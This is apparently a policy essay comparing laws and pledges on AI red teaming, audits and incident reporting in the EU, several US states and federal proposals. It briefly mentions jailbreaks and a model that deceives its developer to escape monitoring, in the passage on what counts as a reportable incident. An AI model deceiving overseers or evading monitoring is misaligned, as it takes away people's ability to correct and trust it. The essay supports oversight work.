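Drug regulation is strongest at the release decision, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency can also require further studies after approval, set a timetable for them, and fine companies that miss it. American nuclear operators must correct problems promptly and, when a problem is significant, find its cause and keep it from happening again. Inspectors stationed at the plant can check that they do. Anthropic voluntarily took a similar corrective step when it restructured its safeguards after a jailbreak.

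AI regulators can't copy all of this yet, because a general-purpose model has no stated use, as a drug does, or list of parts, as an aircraft does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. These are good reasons to hesitate before having an agency hold every model to a fixed pass mark. Developers could still have a duty to reply to findings, because they can explain what they did about a known jailbreak without waiting for evaluation science to mature.

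### What the law requires

By the end of November 2026, several governments had passed rules that touch on red teaming, but only a few oblige anyone to test.

| Rule | When it applies | Who is covered | Must outsiders test or audit? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Not under the Act itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
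| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Mainly the same group | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Mainly the same group | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
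| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designation by 2028, registration by 2029 | Evaluators and auditors | No | None for a developer that skips evaluation |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yes, every six months | None while it is only a bill |
| White House accord | Since September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Promised, not required | None |

Article 55 comes closest to a general legal duty to red team. Developers must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds that independent evaluators should normally take part, though a developer may go ahead without one if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI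 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, so a company could describe a week of access through a chat window as appropriate. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to comply with Article 55.

**Before release**, New York and Illinois rely mainly on publicity. A large developer must publish a report on a new or substantially changed model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may publish this report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law. The public may therefore not learn of a bad result until launch day. None of these state laws requires a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model.

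After release, the main duty is to report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to do so in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois require them to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send New York quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries are useful because much of the danger in 2026 arose before any public release.

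A red team's discovery doesn't normally trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. Under the Illinois text, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception makes sense, since evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to file reports constantly. But a company could learn from such a test that its model evades monitoring and have no duty under this provision to tell anyone. It isn't clear that the Hugging Face break-in would have counted either, because nobody is known to have been hurt and catastrophic property damage starts at $1 billion.

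Incident reports in Illinois will also be exempt from public-records requests. From 2029, the state will publish a yearly summary without companies' names, which may reveal trends but won't help a customer avoid a particular product.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require an independent audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any deviations and recommend improvements. The engrossed text also calls for an assessment of whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, which addresses the problem of no one being responsible for acting on findings. It forbids the company and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, or payment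 to depend on the audit's result.

However, the auditor mainly checks compliance, and much of what the company must comply with is a framework it wrote itself. Suppose a developer's framework promises that a committee will review red-teaming results before every launch. If the committee reads that testers broke the safeguards in six hours and launches anyway, an auditor could find no violation. If the framework had instead promised not to launch with an unrepaired universal jailbreak, the same launch would break the law, because the developer must follow its own framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. A legislature could remove that incentive by writing a few minimum commitments into the law, such as a written decision on every serious finding before release.

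The state fines are small for the companies concerned. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about half an hour of sales, while the EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. If delaying a launch by a week cost such a company $20 million, the state fine alone would not persuade it to wait. New York's original bill set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature cut both by 90%. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fines do, but only if someone notices the violation.

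New York is at least hiring people to monitor AI developers. Its financial regulator has a new office, DIGIT, to oversee them, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and evaluate advanced systems, though it will still need access to the models.

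California has started with the evaluators instead of the developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how SB 813, passed in September, lets an organisation earn a state designation by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to hire these organisations or auditors. The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require developers to hire evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce, but Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November 2026.

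### Promises and secret rules

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promises are voluntary, and NPR took the document as a signal that no federal regulation would follow for now.

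Companies' record on an earlier pledge gives some idea of whether they will act on findings. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and it graded none above B-. The grades matter less than that count, because the group campaigns for stricter conduct and set its own grading scale. Publishing a policy by a fixed date is much easier to do, and easier for outsiders to check, than delaying a profitable model because of a finding.

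Companies can make promises faster than legislatures can pass laws, and a law can later make those promises binding. Illinois, for example, will forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announces an independent audit and then chooses an auditor that isn't independent might have to defend the announcement in court.

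The federal government may already influence some releases. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials have an undisclosed security framework for evaluating which frontier models can be released. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them, and received 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly". His account doesn't make clear how officials apply it. If he is right, a finding in these tests can affect a release, which most published rules don't ensure. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company, or whether a model they cleared had a serious flaw.

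### The costs of making testing compulsory

A compulsory test can become a formality. Once a regulator specifies the prompts, developers will train their models to pass them, and the result will be little guide to how the models respond to other prompts. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". Kalkar and colleagues would limit the damage by tying every verdict to a particular version, use and set of conditions, so that a company couldn't test one product and advertise the result for all of them. It would also help if the law required developers to have their models tested by a competent attacker but let the evaluator choose the attacks.

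Compulsory follow-up could also discourage testing. If every recorded finding triggers a deadline, managers have a reason to test less thoroughly or avoid putting concerns in writing. Aviation regulators have dealt with this partly by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI regulators could similarly be lenient with a company that finds, reports and repairs a flaw, and punish one that hides it. Independent testers whom the company can't stop would make hiding flaws riskier.

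Small developers can fairly complain that fixed costs burden them more. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million, but 20% of the revenue of one with $10 million. The state laws largely avoid this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unclear duties are especially hard on companies without a large legal department.

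But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up might train an extremely capable model before it has much revenue. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would be exempt from the Illinois audit. A better rule would require serious testing of any model with dangerous capabilities and provide public money to help small developers pay for the tests.

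The shortage of evaluators is the most difficult problem. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, and the same few organisations appear repeatedly, some of them funded by developers they help to evaluate. If a law required ten large developers to be assessed every six months, and each assessment took five specialists three months, the work would need 25 people full time, which seems manageable. Requiring one assessment a year of 500 hospital, bank and government systems, with the same effort for each, would take another 625 people. If the law came into force before those people existed, companies would hire whoever was available, and a poor audit might be worse than none because customers would trust it.

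Lawmakers can reserve the specialists for higher-risk uses. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that promote or perform evaluations, accept that many AI tools don't need an independent evaluator. If one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, for example, they say only the screening may justify outside verification. The decision would depend on how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are.

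A duty to answer findings would need far fewer people. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study appeared over three and a half years, or about 51 a year across the whole industry. If investigating and publicly answering each one took one person three weeks, the industry would need about three full-time staff. Repairs would take more work, but a developer could decline to make one if it gave its reasons. Even the smallest developer covered by these laws could spare the staff to write that reply.
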